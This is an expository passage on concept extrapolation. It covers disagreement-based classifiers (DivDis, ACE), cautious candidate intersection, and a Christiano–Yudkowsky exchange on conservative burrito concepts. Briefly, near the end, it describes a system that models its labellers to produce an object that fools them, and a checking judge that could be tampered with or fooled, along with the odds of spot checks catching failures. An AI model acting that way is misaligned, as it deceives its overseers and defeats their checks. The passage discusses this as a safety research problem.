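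Developers need no separating examples to remove a direction, but they must find the right one and recognise what it stands for. Removing the wrong one can make a model worse, as Li and colleagues found when they removed directions after training. Removal may also fail if the intended and unwanted behaviours depend on the same direction. Somebody must also have thought of the concept, since a developer who never considered radioactive carbon would not look for its direction.

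### Classifiers that disagree

A machine might find the competing features itself and ask its users which one they meant. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a thin drain, because doctors have already begun treatment. A network trained on such pictures can learn to detect drains and then miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a method called DivDis for cases like this. It uses one network with two or more outputs, or "heads", each of which is a separate classifier. The method has two stages:

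1. Train every head to give the right answers on the labelled examples. At the same time, train the heads to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled cases from the setting where people will use the system.
2. Find the unlabelled cases on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

With the X-rays, one head might come to detect the disease and the other the drain, and a single picture of an untreated patient would be enough to tell them apart. The first stage aims for independence rather than maximum disagreement, which has a trivial solution. If one head detects drains, a second head that reverses the first head's answers on the unlabelled pictures disagrees with it every time but still uses the drain.

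Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds in which every labelled waterbird was over water and every labelled landbird was over land. The unlabelled photographs also included waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. They measured each system's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for two networks trained in the usual way. Using labels to choose between the two ordinary networks raised their result only to 36.0 per cent, because both had learned much the same thing. On tasks of this kind, DivDis with four labels did better than two other methods with 128.

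DivDis did less well on a collection of celebrity photographs where the misleading feature was only partly reliable, scoring 55.0 per cent on the hardest group. A rival method scored 81.1 per cent when its designers could use group labels to adjust its settings, but only 40.6 per cent when they could not.

The designers don't have to name the competing features beforehand, which improves on adding examples by hand. But they need unlabelled cases that have some of those features without the others. A hospital may well have unlabelled X-rays of untreated patients. The gemologist, however, has no pictures of stones that nobody will examine until after *t*, so a "green" head and a "grue" head would give the same output for every picture she could supply.

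Armstrong, who devised the radioactive burrito, calls the general task **concept extrapolation**, which means extending a concept sensibly when the features it relied on no longer occur together. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he describes pictures that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but the left half of the upper digit would sort the pictures just as well, and so would hundreds of other pieces. From unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, the learner can tell that the upper and lower digits vary separately. If the unlabelled pictures combined mismatched left and right halves instead, the learner would find different features. The choice of predicates therefore depends partly on the unlabelled data, and so on whoever collects them.

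Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) changed the heads' training objective in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Two independent heads that each output "yes" half the time will disagree on half of the cases. If only a tenth of the X-rays show disease without a drain or a drain without disease, training for independence will push the heads away from the features the designers hoped to find. With ACE, the designers instead set a minimum rate of disagreement. Given 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a minimum of 10 per cent, ACE picks the 50 pictures most likely to get "no" from the first head and "yes" from the second, and the 50 most likely to get the opposite answers. It then trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those pictures, and repeats the process as the heads change.

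Across six datasets, each method did best when its assumption was right. DivDis did best when the two features disagreed on half the unlabelled cases, and D-BAT, a related method, did best when they disagreed on all of them. ACE with a minimum of 10 per cent beat the others when the true rate of disagreement was 10 per cent, but with a minimum of 50 per cent it did poorly at lower rates. Daniels and colleagues also assume that the boundaries of human concepts run through sparsely populated regions of the network's internal space. As with the plumber's pipes, which regions are sparse depends on the scale, which in this case comes from the network.

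Armstrong's group also applied ACE to CoinRun. According to *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with the coin in a new place, only 3.63 percentage points more than a program that moved and jumped to the right at random. The ACE agent kept learning in the new levels but was given no reward information there. The group reported that a cautious version, which went for both the coin and the end of the level, doubled the standard agent's margin over the random program. A version that asked a person once which goal was right more than quadrupled that margin. One answer was enough because the agent had already narrowed the possible goals to two.

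Disagreement methods still depend on the network's inductive biases. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Which algorithm was best depended on the unlabelled data, and adding more heads did not solve the problem. In *DIVERSE*, Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026) instead generate alternatives by searching for small adjustments to a trained network that change its predictions but not its accuracy. This avoids retraining, but someone still has to decide which of the resulting networks has the intended concept.

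### Accepting only what every candidate accepts

A learner with several candidate concepts could act before anyone has chosen between them by accepting a new case only if it fits every candidate. This is the rule of the narrowest fitting concept again, but a learner that can ask for labels can also rule out some of the candidates.

Suppose that it starts with 1,024 candidates, one of which is right. If it can find a case that half of them accept, either answer from the teacher rules out 512. Ten such labels leave one candidate, since 1,024 is 2^10. Labels chosen at random usually take longer. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) compared the two strategies on eight candidate models of cause and effect. Experiments chosen for disagreement found the right model in 1.50 rounds on average, and randomly chosen ones took 2.24. (Fewer than three rounds can be enough there because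 an experiment may have more than two outcomes.)

Ten labels are enough only if each label rules out half of the remaining candidates. If each candidate instead accepts one new case that no other candidate accepts, a "no" rules out only one candidate, and the learner may need 1,023 labels.

If the right concept is not among the candidates, the learner can become confident in a wrong one. After ten even splits, each of the 1,024 candidates has a different pattern of ten answers. These are all the possible patterns, so one candidate will match the teacher's answers, whatever they are. The learner will then be as sure of that candidate as it would have been of the right concept. Another label may expose the mistake, but then no candidates are left, and no number of labels can add the missing concept. A single mistaken label causes a similar problem because it rules out the right concept.

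The obvious precaution is to start with a longer list, but this makes the learner accept less. Suppose that there are 1,000 new green stones, all of which the right concept accepts. The table shows how many the learner accepts as wrong candidates join the right one:

| Wrong candidates added | Each rejects one stone, a different one each time | Each rejects a random tenth of the stones |
|---|---|---|
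| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 999 | 900 |
| 10 | 990 | about 349 |
| 100 | 900 | almost certainly 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | almost certainly 0 |

Each candidate in the middle column classifies 99.9 per cent of the new stones correctly, yet a thousand of them together stop the learner from accepting any. Labels hardly help, because each stone the teacher accepts rules out only the one candidate that rejected it. The learner can then accept that stone, but the teacher has already judged it. In the right-hand column, each stone the teacher accepts rules out about a tenth of the remaining wrong candidates, so about 66 labels on randomly chosen stones would reduce a thousand wrong candidates to fewer than one on average. How well the learner recovers therefore depends on how the candidates are related as well as on how many there are.

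Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, raised a similar problem about goals. Someone's wish for a high bank balance could be extended as "always high" or as "high until the Bitcoin blockchain (a public record of transactions) reaches a certain length, and low afterwards". Once the blockchain reaches that length, the two goals conflict, so a cautious system has no action that satisfies both. Armstrong replied that combining goals cautiously was a placeholder, not a complete method. He would ignore candidates like grue, which flip for no apparent reason, unless the person's behaviour gave some sign of the flip. This is sensible advice for a designer, but it relies on people to judge which changes are relevant, and that judgement already favours some predicates over others.

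### Choosing what is most probably a burrito

Weighing the candidates by probability avoids the paralysis. Christiano (2016), an AI safety researcher who commented on Arbital's conservative concepts, proposed starting with a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean. The system would then make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing.

If the thousand wrong candidates, which each reject a different green stone, equally share 1 per cent of the probability and the right concept has the other 99, each new green stone has a 99.999 per cent chance of belonging. The learner can then accept every one of these stones, whereas the cautious rule accepts none. But this result depends on the weights, and a learner that gave "grue" 99 per cent would accept blue stones after *t* just as confidently.

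Yudkowsky doubted that the proposal was conservative. Suppose the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale. A system that maximises the probability of a positive label might produce something further from stale than any burrito a cook has made. Or it might model the labellers and produce a strange object whose appearance would make them certain it was a burrito.

Yudkowsky allowed that a rich enough set of hypotheses might keep the system near its examples. Suppose the accepted burritos are 20 to 40 minutes old and the rejected ones are a day old. If every hypothesis sets only a maximum age somewhere between 40 minutes and a day, a burrito with an age of zero is as likely to qualify as one that is 30 minutes old, so nothing keeps the system near its examples. If the hypothesis that a burrito must be at least 20 minutes old is given a probability of 1 per cent,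 the 30-minute-old burrito still has a 100 per cent chance of qualifying, but the new one has a 99 per cent chance. The burritos most likely to qualify are then within the age range of the examples, but only because someone included that hypothesis. Yudkowsky also thought that asking directly for a narrow concept might be easier to engineer than relying on a learner to generate enough alternatives.

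### Replacing the examples with a check

Three days later, Christiano (2016) suggested a larger change. He felt "hopeless" about getting a system to extend the concept of a burrito from examples in the intended way. He proposed instead to define a burrito as whatever a checking process would identify as one, given enough time. People must actually be able to run this process. The learner then only has to avoid mistakes about the process's result. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a system rewarded for passing the check can make things that definitely pass, and nobody has to build in a preference for narrow concepts.

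The gemologist has no such check before *t* because she can't yet look at emerald 1,001, but a burrito maker can hand over its next burrito to be checked before anyone eats it. Which predicate the twenty examples support then matters much less, as long as the check is right.

Yudkowsky thought the check would be much harder to build than a system that generalises cautiously from sample burritos, because it would have to detect every poison that people could recognise with enough time and computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a machine that nobody could tamper with or fool by using a poison its builders didn't know about.

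Christiano replied that much depends on how powerful the judge has to be. If it needs only somewhat more ability than the burrito maker, the resources required may be manageable. If the judge examines one burrito in a hundred and uses fifty times the maker's resources on each of those, checking increases total resource use by only 50%.

Occasional checks work better during training than when the product is in use. If one burrito in a hundred is bad and the judge examines one in a hundred at random, it will find a bad one about once in every 10,000 burritos, by which time the maker will have produced about a hundred bad ones. This does no harm in training, when nobody eats them. Once people eat the burritos, safety depends either on checking every one, which costs fifty times as much as making it, or on the learner having extended the judge's past verdicts correctly. Christiano thought a modestly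 stronger judge would probably be enough. He expected that some strategy would let the judge win, but called this the biggest open problem for his approach.
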